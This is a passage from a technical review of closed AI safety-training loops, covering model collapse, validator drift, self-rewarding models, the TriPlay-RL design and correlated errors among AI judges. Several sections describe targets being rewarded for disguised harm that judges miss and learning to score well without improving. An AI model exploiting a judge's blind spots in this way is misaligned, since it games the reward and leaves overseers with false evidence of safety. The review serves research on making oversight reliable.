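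The difference in definitions also makes later claims hard to compare. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, which fits both sets of experiments. It adds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. This second claim conflicts with the TinyStories results if collapse means an error that keeps growing, but not necessarily if it means any loss of quality.

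SEAS, MAGIC and AdvGame keep going back to their original data, so a kind of request can't disappear from their sources by chance. MART comes closer to replacing its original data because each round builds on the tester's prompts from the previous one. Its developers could reduce the risk of losing a kind of request by also drawing some prompts from the original hand-curated set each round. For a store of tests, a simpler remedy is to keep the old cases and rerun them.

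### How accurate a filter must be

Neither experiment filtered the generated data, whereas a safety loop trains only on what its validator accepts or rewards. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtering is good enough for one round of training. In their setup, a generator assigns examples to one of two classes and mislabels a share p of them. A verifier, which plays the validator's role, keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the mislabelled ones. A new model then trains on the kept examples.

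The outcome depends on whether p is above or below a breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p, the share of generated labels that are wrong, is below the breakdown point p*, and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. If the validator keeps a share φ of correct examples and a share ψ of wrong ones, the filtered data contains correct and wrong examples in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, and p* is the value of p that makes the two amounts equal. For a validator that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 75%, so filtering can produce an accurate model even when well over half of the original labels are wrong.

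The theorem covers simple linear classifiers and certain well-behaved data distributions. It also assumes that the filter judges each example independently and, in this simplified form, has the same pass rates for both classes. When the validator has a blind spot for one kind of attack, it passes harmful answers to that attack about as often as safe ones, so ψ roughly equals φ and the breakdown point is about 50%, the same as with no filter. If most of the target's answers to that attack were harmful, the formula would predict that training makes the problem worse, even if the validator worked well overall.

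Feng and colleagues then tried filtering with real language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a large set of news articles with human-written summaries. It then summarised all the articles, and they compared several ways of choosing which summaries to train on:

- Choosing the summaries that shared the most words with the human versions worked best. Training on the top eighth gave better results than training on the entire human-written set.
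- Choosing with Llama 2 itself, by keeping the summaries it considered most probable, also produced a better model than the original.
- Choosing in the same way with a fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as choosing at random.

A stronger model is therefore not always a better filter. Developers can check a validator more directly by having people label a sample of the target's answers as good or bad, then measuring how often the validator passes each. They would need to do this separately for each kind of attack, because an average could hide poor performance on one kind.

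### Repeated selection by a score

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when selection continues for many rounds. In their setup, the generator produces K candidates, and a person or program picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next generator is trained on the picks.

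The average of e^r, where r is the reward, provably rises every round until the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Those outputs keep the proportions they had relative to each other in the starting model. The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit, that the starting model sometimes produces outputs at that limit, and that each new model fits the selected data perfectly. The calculation includes no sampling error, so the loss of variety comes entirely from the selection.

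When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^r and rescales. Apart from the strength of the optimisation, this is the same rule as in the example with four kinds of answer. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem gives the same final mix of safe guidance and missed harm. Training on filtered answers can therefore have the same effect as reinforcement learning against the validator's score, even though the model is only trained to copy examples.

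Their image experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes. They then rewarded images for how confidently a classifier recognised them, whatever the class. The output still became increasingly uneven across classes, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. A safety validator that recognised safe answers more confidently on some topics could similarly favour those topics without anyone intending it.

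Adding fixed reference data in every round can limit the change. Ferbach and colleagues proved a limit for the case where each selected output is chosen from K candidates, selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, and the starting model matches the reference data. If K is four and selected outputs make up one sixth of the data, their bound implies that no kind of answer can become more than 2.5 times as common as in the reference data, so missed harm that started at 2% could never exceed 5%.

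In the earlier example, 28% of the untrained target's answers were openly harmful. If the reference data came from that model, at least 23% of the new model's answers would still be openly harmful, so a safety loop would need reference answers that people had already checked. The 1/K condition is strict for a loop that relies mainly on generated answers, although it is only a sufficient condition. In the image experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced when selected images made up a third of the data.

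Reference data gives less protection if someone deliberately distorts the selection. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not defend against this.

### Convergence towards a biased validator

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a validator that only accepts or rejects examples. They again used linear regression, with true weights θ*. The validator has its own estimate, θc, and accepts examples that are close enough to what θc predicts. The distance between θc and θ* is the validator's bias.

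A single round of filtering reduces the random error in the model's estimate but can add some of the validator's bias, so it helps when the reduction is larger than the added bias. But over many rounds, the model's weights converge to θc, whether or not θc is correct. Yi and colleagues proved this for a particular choice of inputs, with the number of accepted examples growing without limit. A stricter validator makes the weights converge faster, but still to θc.

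An invented example with one weight shows how progress can reverse. The true value is 10, the validator's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model and the validator. The table gives the model's distance from the true value, ignoring random noise.

| Starting estimate | Error at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
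| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |

A poor model improves until it is about as good as the validator. The model that starts at 8 passes close to the true value on its way to the validator's estimate, so stopping after two rounds would give a better result than continuing. The model that starts at 10.5 is already more accurate than the validator and only gets worse. A filter that improves an early version of a target can therefore make a later version worse once the target is more accurate than the validator.

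Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that generated handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images and then retrained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a validator rated most realistic. With a validator trained on 60,000 real images, the model's FID, a measure of difference from real images (lower is better), reached 21.17. A model trained directly on all 60,000 scored 17.56. With weaker validators, image quality plateaued early or declined.

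Another experiment retrained SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news over 15 rounds. Its scores rose and then levelled off with filtering, but stayed near their starting point without it. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment shows the benefit of an accurate filter but doesn't test how a biased one affects a language model.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) comes closer to that test, using a reward model to filter answers to mathematics problems. With the same amount of data in every round, performance first improved and then declined. Increasing the amount each round usually produced steadier gains, although some runs still declined after very long fine-tuning. The rise and later decline fit Yi and colleagues' prediction for a slightly biased validator, but the experiment doesn't separate that bias from sampling error. The better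 results with growing datasets suggest that sampling error contributed to the decline.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines organisations that have too little real data to build an unbiased filter. It proposes that several organisations score synthetic data against a shared reference, so that no single organisation's bias decides which data is kept. The equivalent in a safety loop would be to pool verdicts from validators built on different data.

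*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies social bias in language models retrained on biographies they generated. One control is a model trained repeatedly on human-written biographies alone. A safety experiment would also need such a control, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effects of repeated training for the effects of synthetic data.

The convergence results so far all assume that the validator's standard stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets the preferences used for selection change along with the model. Its experiments cover images and a GPT-2 model trained on news articles. The changing preferences alter where the system can settle, so the model may follow a changing standard as well as lose variety. Carefully chosen reference data can help steer the result.

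## Drift in a validator that is retrained on its own verdicts

Most safety loops freeze the validator, so it can't improve while training keeps steering the target towards outputs it misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives this as the reason an early design retrained the validator. But a validator that learns from its own verdicts may also learn to repeat its mistakes, and nothing inside the loop would reveal them.

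### Three changes that people call drift

Validator drift is a change over time in how well the validator's verdicts match the true standard. The most obvious cause is a change to the validator. A developer may retrain the validator, or, as Dietz and colleagues point out, a company that sells access to a model may update or retire it without notice.

A validator's agreement with the intended human policy can also change while the validator stays the same, because the cases change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of this agreement as new kinds of cases arrive. A safety loop produces new kinds of cases by design, since the tester learns new attacks and the target learns new ways to answer.

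Finally, the owners may revise the standard on purpose. A company might decide that its chatbot should no longer give medicine doses without mentioning a pharmacist. Some answers that were acceptable last month would now count as failures, although neither the validator nor the cases had changed. Kleinkop and colleagues count policy changes as a cause of judge drift, but it helps to treat them separately because the remedy is to teach the validator the new rule, not to restore its old behaviour.

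Kleinkop and colleagues also measured the effect of a change in the cases. They used 600 online-shopping chatbot conversations in German and English, which people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each judge scored 500 turns in sequence, and the mix of human scores changed abruptly after turn 214. One judge kept its original instructions, while an optimiser could rewrite the others' instructions at six points, using the human scores seen so far. No model weights changed in either case.

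In one type of sequence, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, a method that rewrote only the scoring guide had a median error of 0.37 points just before the change, 58% lower than the judge with the original instructions. Just after the change, the method's error was 0.66, 12% higher than the original judge's. After two more chances to rewrite the guide, it was 0.52, 25% lower than the original judge's.

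These figures imply that the original judge's error fell from between 0.8 and 0.9 to about 0.6 when the cases changed, even though the judge itself hadn't. The rewritten judge lost its advantage, probably because it had fitted the earlier cases too closely, though Kleinkop and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't establish this. The later recovery relied on human scores that arrived immediately after every turn, which a closed loop doesn't have.

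### Telling the causes apart

Dietz and colleagues suggest a test for systems that retrain on their own output. The developer has people label a set of cases, keeps the set out of training, and measures the system's agreement with those labels after every round. Because the cases and labels stay fixed, any change in agreement beyond random variation must come from the system.

A frozen validator would get the same result on this set every time, however badly it handled new attacks. Separating all three causes takes three measurements:

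1. Run the current validator on the fixed set and compare it with the original labels. A change in agreement means that the validator has changed.
2. Have people label a sample of each round's new cases by the original standard, and run a saved copy of the original validator on it. If agreement differs from the original result on the fixed set, the cases have changed.
3. Have people relabel part of the fixed set by the current standard. If the labels change, so has the standard, or the way people apply it.

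Suppose the original validator agreed with people on 90% of the fixed set, and five rounds later the current validator agrees with the current standard on only 75% of new cases. The saved copy of the original validator agrees with the original standard on 82% of the new cases, so the change in cases accounts for 8 of the 15 lost points. The current validator agrees with the original standard on 78% of the same cases, so retraining accounts for another 4. The revised standard accounts for the last 3.

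Retraining might look harmless or even helpful on the fixed set, because those cases date from before the tester and target changed. A developer who measures only the fixed set can therefore miss that the validator has become worse at judging the cases it now receives.

### How verdicts become labels

In the fully closed version, Vₜ is the validator in round t, and one round works as follows:

1. The tester writes requests and the target answers them, producing a set of cases, Cₜ.
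2. The validator gives each case x a verdict, Vₜ(x).
3. The tester and target train on these verdicts, which affects what the next set of cases, Cₜ₊₁, will contain.
4. The validator trains to give the verdict Vₜ(x) for each case x, and becomes Vₜ₊₁.

The true standard appears nowhere in these steps. It influences the loop only through the data that shaped the first validator.

If the validator always gave the same verdict on a case and learned its labels perfectly, step 4 would not change its verdicts on the cases it trained on. But language models often give different verdicts on the same case. Developers commonly combine several verdicts into one label, which is more stable than a single verdict. Training on that label makes the validator more consistent, whether or not the label is correct.

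In an invented example, 70% of cases are clear, and the validator judges each of these correctly 90% of the time. The other 30% contain harm disguised by polite, careful wording, which the validator recognises only 40% of the time. In each round, the developer asks for three verdicts on every case and trains the validator on the majority verdict. If p is the chance that a single verdict is correct, the chance that the majority is correct is 3p² − 2p³, which becomes the new p.

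| Round | Disguised harm recognised | Agreement with itself | Agreement with the true standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 82.5% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 28.4% | 87.5% | 78.4% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 90.5% | 75.9% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 94.6% | 73.0% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 70.0% |

The validator's agreement with itself, meaning the chance that two separate verdicts on the same case match, rises in every round. Its agreement with the true standard rises at first, because it stops making occasional mistakes on clear cases, and then falls as it learns to pass all disguised harm.

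Retraining on majority verdicts can improve a validator on the kinds of case it judges correctly more than half the time, but it makes the validator worse on those it usually gets wrong. If the validator had started by recognising disguised harm 60% of the time, the same training would have raised that rate towards 100%.

The table keeps the mix of cases constant. In a real loop, the share of disguised-harm cases would probably grow, because the target is rewarded whenever one passes. If they made up half of all cases by the fourth round, the validator would agree with itself 91% of the time and with the true standard only 55% of the time.

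Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, call this general problem *meta-evaluation drift*. They survey 373 studies and warn that a chain of models judging one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgement. A shared preference for fluent over accurate answers could grow this way. They present drift as a risk and don't estimate how often it happens.

### An experiment with 4,096 possible outputs

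*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) studies a judge and a model that train together in a setting small enough to measure exactly. It is a blog post with public code and has not been peer reviewed. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, rather than language, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge.

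A small neural network called the policy stands in for the target, and there is no tester. The policy assigns a probability to every output. Another small network, the judge, scores the outputs, and its initial scores partly reflect their true quality.

Because the list of outputs is complete, Sarr could calculate the policy's average true quality without sampling error. *Alignment* here means the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. Sarr also tracked the spread of the policy's choices and the average score the judge gave the policy.

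In the baseline, the judge retrained on the policy's outputs after every policy update. Sarr ran this five times with different random seeds. True quality rose sharply in the first round and then hardly changed, and one run settled at a much worse level than the rest. By the third round, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge's alignment fell, most steeply at the start, but the score it gave the policy kept rising.

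The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between the baseline and direct grounding each change recovered.

| Condition | True quality | Judge's alignment | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: judge retrains after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 | 0% |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 | 3% |
| Average score of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 | 25% |
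| Judge reset towards its starting state at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 | 28% |
| Judge retrains once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 | 51% |
| The same, with a small held-out correction | 1.977 | 0.715 | 62% |
| Direct grounding in true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 | 100% |

Freezing the judge stopped its drift but raised quality by only 0.016, because the judge kept its original errors. Direct grounding gave the judge access to true quality during training, which is impossible in practice. Its result shows the policy could have done much better with a more accurate judge.

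The judge that retrained slowly ended with lower alignment than the frozen one, but its policy was considerably better. Sarr's explanation is that slower updates give the policy more time to explore before the judge changes, whereas a frozen judge can't adapt at all. The alignment figure may also be a poor guide to the policy's final quality, because it covers all 4,096 outputs, while that quality depends mostly on how the judge ranks the best few.

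For the held-out correction, Sarr periodically trained the judge on a small random sample of outputs labeled with their true quality. This helped mainly when the judge also updated slowly, and it added less benefit than slowing the judge's updates had on its own.

Sarr tried several settings for most of the remedies and reported the best of each. With five runs per setting, some of the smaller differences could be luck, including the one between 1.912 and 1.977. Averaging several judges, for example, raised the mean by avoiding the one bad run but didn't improve on the best results. The experiment shows that drift can occur in a very simple loop, but its numbers don't carry over to language models.

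### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that a judge could improve over a few rounds of this kind of training. They used one model both to answer prompts and to judge the answers. They first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The model wrote the judging examples, and the team kept those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

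In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and scored every answer three times. The team averaged each answer's scores and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest.

The team compared the model's verdicts with human rankings that it had kept out of training. For each pair of answers, they recorded whether the model put them in the same order as people did:

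- With no judging examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs.
- With the judging examples, agreement rose to 78.7%.
- After one round of training on its own scores, it was 80.4%.
- After another round, it was 81.7%.

Human rankings therefore contributed 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3. Some other measures stopped improving after the first round. The model reproduced the complete human ranking for 14.3% of prompts after each round, and the answers it gave full marks were people's favourites slightly less often after the second round than after the first.

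Yuan and colleagues used the model's verdicts to train it to write better answers, but added no new judging examples after the start. The judge changed only because it shared its weights with the model that wrote the answers. The researchers suggest that it improved because judging is also an instruction-following task. This recursion is weaker than the one described above, in which the validator trains directly on its verdicts.

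Answers also more than doubled in average length, which may have helped them win comparisons judged by GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues did no safety evaluation and expected the gains to run out. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) found such a limit in related experiments. In an experiment that started from a version of Llama 3 and used a language model as the judge, two win rates fell in the third round, from 21.8% to 16.9% and from 22.4% to 19.8%. Reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop.

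Another 2024 method, *meta-rewarding*, was meant to train the judge more directly. The model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgements and picks the better ones, so that it learns to judge as well as to answer. Sarr describes the held-out correction as a toy version of this, but Sarr's corrections used true labels rather than a model's preferences.

*Self-taught evaluators* get their labels from how the answers were made. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method starts with human-written instructions and produces a good answer and a deliberately worse one for each. The evaluator then judges each pair and trains on its own reasoning only when it picked the answer meant to be better. This is a rough outside check on its verdicts, provided the worse answer really is worse. The survey notes that many such methods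 still depend on human-written prompts, initial training on human data, or judging rules that people devised.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies self-rewarding to individual steps of mathematical reasoning. The model first learns to judge steps, and each later version then trains on preferences produced by the previous one.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes self-rewarding training mathematically, including a version where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. With perfect training and a strength setting of 1, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable after one round and 16 times after two. This shifts probability toward answers that were already more probable without adding any information about which answer is right. A harmful answer gains in the same way if it starts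 out more probable.

### More consistent answers from a self-judging model

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) measured consistency and correctness separately in a model that judged its own moral arguments. The researchers started with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program checked that each dilemma, as they had encoded it, contained two duties that nobody could fulfil together.

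For each training prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair in both orders, making 56 judgements. If the verdict changed when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie. The model's overall preferences became the reward. The judge shared the model's weights, so it changed at every training step.

The trained model gave more consistent answers. On a test of morally ambiguous scenarios, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But the model sided with the person telling the story about as often as before training (44.0% of posts, compared with 45.3%). It also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, and its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

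De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the judge, before and after training, on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On the pairs where both versions reached a clear verdict, the judge chose the argument that people preferred 82.4% of the time before training and 82.2% after, so by that measure it had not drifted. However, it reached no clear verdict on 47.3% of all pairs after training, up from 33.5%, mostly because it reversed its choice when the order of the arguments changed.

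A test on a fixed set should therefore count missing and unstable verdicts as well as wrong ones. Unlike in the majority-vote example, the model's answers became more consistent while its verdicts became less consistent. Its training rewarded good arguments rather than good verdicts. The researchers trained each version only once and never trained against a fixed judge, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from self-judgement.

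### When the same judge steers and measures

Drift is harder to notice if the validator is also used to measure progress. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this kind of *circular evaluation* with search systems, although their judge stayed fixed. They compared rankings of the top 60 entries from a 2024 competition based on human judgements with rankings based on UMBRELA, a language model tool that grades how relevant a document is.

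At first, the two rankings ordered roughly 8% of system pairs differently, which gives a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) of 0.84. The researchers then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results. The reordered results scored better on people's judgements, so the judge was useful for building a better system.

UMBRELA was much less useful for measuring the improvement. Human and UMBRELA rankings of the reordered systems disagreed on 18% of pairs, and tau fell to 0.63 overall and was only 0.44 among the top 20 systems. UMBRELA scored 12 systems above 0.95 out of 1, while the same systems' scores based on human judgements were between 0.68 and 0.72.

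If a safety loop measures progress with its own validator and retrains that validator each round, a rising score could mean that the target has improved, that it has learned to score well without improving, or that the validator has become more lenient. Running the final validator on saved answers from the first round would help detect leniency, because if the same answers now score higher, the validator has changed. Showing which version was right would still require labels from outside the loop.

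### How closed TriPlay-RL is

*TriPlay-RL*, the main example of a safety loop that retrains the tester, the target and the validator, reports that the validator steadily improved. The three roles start as separate copies of the same Qwen3 model and take turns training. The validator classifies each of the target's answers as harmful, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful guidance, and the target receives a reward of −1, 0 or +1 respectively.

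Its accuracy on a set of 3,000 labelled answers changed as follows:

| Size of the Qwen3 model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion | 97.0% | 98.2% |

TriPlay-RL's validator doesn't learn from its own verdicts, so these results don't necessarily contradict the prediction that a retrained validator drifts away from the true standard. Its training labels come from other models. Several safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and further models help to separate refusals from useful guidance.

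This breaks the recursion at step 4, because the validator's labels come from models that the loop doesn't retrain. The validator still trains on cases that the loop produced, and the tester and target still learn from its verdicts. In Sarr's terms, the design is closer to a judge with regular outside correction than to the baseline. The voting models could still share mistakes, which the validator would then learn.

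The test set also makes the validator's task easier than it would be in the loop. The team built it by instructing Qwen3-8B to produce each of the three kinds of answer, so every answer had an intended label. They then labelled the answers again automatically, kept only those whose two labels matched, and had experts check the result. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the borderline answers on which a validator is most likely to fail.

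The test answers came from an ordinary Qwen3-8B model, not from a target trained for many rounds against the validator. The test set can therefore detect some damage from retraining, but it can't show whether the validator still recognises harm in the trained target's answers. The paper also calls the set an "internal training dataset" built for evaluation, so the validator may have trained on it.

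The accuracy figures are also uneven. After training, the 4-billion-parameter validator still misclassified 44% of the test answers. The gap between the untrained 8-billion and 14-billion models is so wide that it may partly reflect how well they followed the required output format. Training the largest model produced about 36 more correct answers out of 3,000.

TriPlay-RL tested its tester with a more independent judge, GPT-5.2, which decided whether attacks on three models had succeeded. Each model was either absent from the loop's training or tested in its original form. With the largest tester, the success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model of similar size. The tester had therefore learned more than how to trigger its own validator. However, these tests provide little evidence of the validator's accuracy because GPT-5.2 had replaced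 it.

The attack success rate against the largest target model fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024. Both benchmarks are public, so the test prompts came from outside the loop, but the main text doesn't name the judge for these tests.

The design that the paper calls a closed loop is partly open because it starts from 200 public attack prompts, takes the validator's labels from other models, and uses GPT-5.2 and human experts in its evaluation. The paper warns that evaluation errors may grow over repeated rounds.

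The paper includes no version that freezes only the validator while the other two roles keep training, so the results don't show how much retraining the validator helped. It also includes no version that trains the validator on its own verdicts. Running both versions alongside the original design, with people labelling a sample of the target's answers after each round, would directly test whether the outside votes prevent drift.

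## Errors that the models in the loop share

TriPlay-RL trains its validator on the votes of several safety models, so that if one model makes a mistake, the others can outvote it. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes. But language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from each other's output, so they may make the same mistakes.

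### Correlated error, self-preference and leakage

Two models have *correlated errors* if they are wrong about the same cases more often than would happen by chance, given their separate error rates. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. *Preference leakage* is a judge's tendency to overrate a model trained on data written by the judge or a closely related model.

Suppose model A writes example answers, a target model trains on them, and A then judges the target. Preference leakage occurs if A gives the target extra credit for writing in A's style. Self-preference occurs if A gives extra credit to answers it wrote. A and an unrelated model B have a correlated error if both pass an answer that recommends a dangerous mix of cleaning products because neither has learned about the hazard.

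A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge other than the model under test. Avoiding leakage also requires knowing where the tested model's training data came from, and companies often don't publish this. Even models with no known connection can make correlated errors.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose three judges each independently miss 10% of harmful answers. A majority vote misses a harmful answer only if at least two judges miss it, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time.

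Now suppose that 8% of harmful answers fool all three judges, and each judge misses another 2% independently of the others. Each judge still misses 10%, so testing the judges one at a time would give the same results as before. But the majority vote now misses about 8.1%, and adding judges that also miss the shared 8% would barely lower that rate.

| Number of judges | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 8% of harms fool every judge |
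|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 8.0% |

A target that trains against this vote gets little reward for fooling one judge but the full reward for fooling every judge, so training favours the errors that the vote can't remove. The invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' study were errors of this kind, as they fooled both small and large judges.

Researchers often summarise a panel by its effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones). In the example with a shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.78, so the three judges are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points out that the formula doesn't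 predict how accurate the majority will be.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

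Some of this agreement would occur between any two test-takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement in the larger collection was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Different company names are therefore weak evidence that two models' errors are independent.

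Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, and the measure is 0.5. CAPA also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option, and it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

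Answering multiple-choice questions differs from judging, but studies of judges found a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings.

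Hossain and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. One of their tests used 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
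| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models came from different companies but had the most strongly correlated errors. With only 300 pairs, the differences of a few points between the majority votes could be due to chance. The same three models averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a more general test, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56.

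Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of the high correlation, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 4% of labels were wrong, and three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise made independent errors, their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on their main panel of open-weight judges. But those judges make many more errors of their own, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

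Shared errors also make progress look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one set of answers looked significantly better when every judge's vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each case counted once.

Asking one model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. A judge of a different type may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model called Jev. In 82 of 83 cases that Jev confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer, though some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

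### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that shares a model's mistakes also tends to overrate that model. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

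Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves, using 9 judges and 39 models. Each model answered the same 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

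AdvGame's judge and target are also both Qwen2.5 models. When the judge compares two of the target's answers, any general bias towards the target would cancel out, but if both models failed to recognise some kind of harm, that error would remain.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) created related models on purpose. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each model's answers, then had the three original models judge comparisons between the trained copies.

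The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, the score is 20% if each student gets a 60% win rate from its own judge and 40% from the other. The average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

Using GPT-4o and Gemini, the team also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

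| Model that wrote the training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

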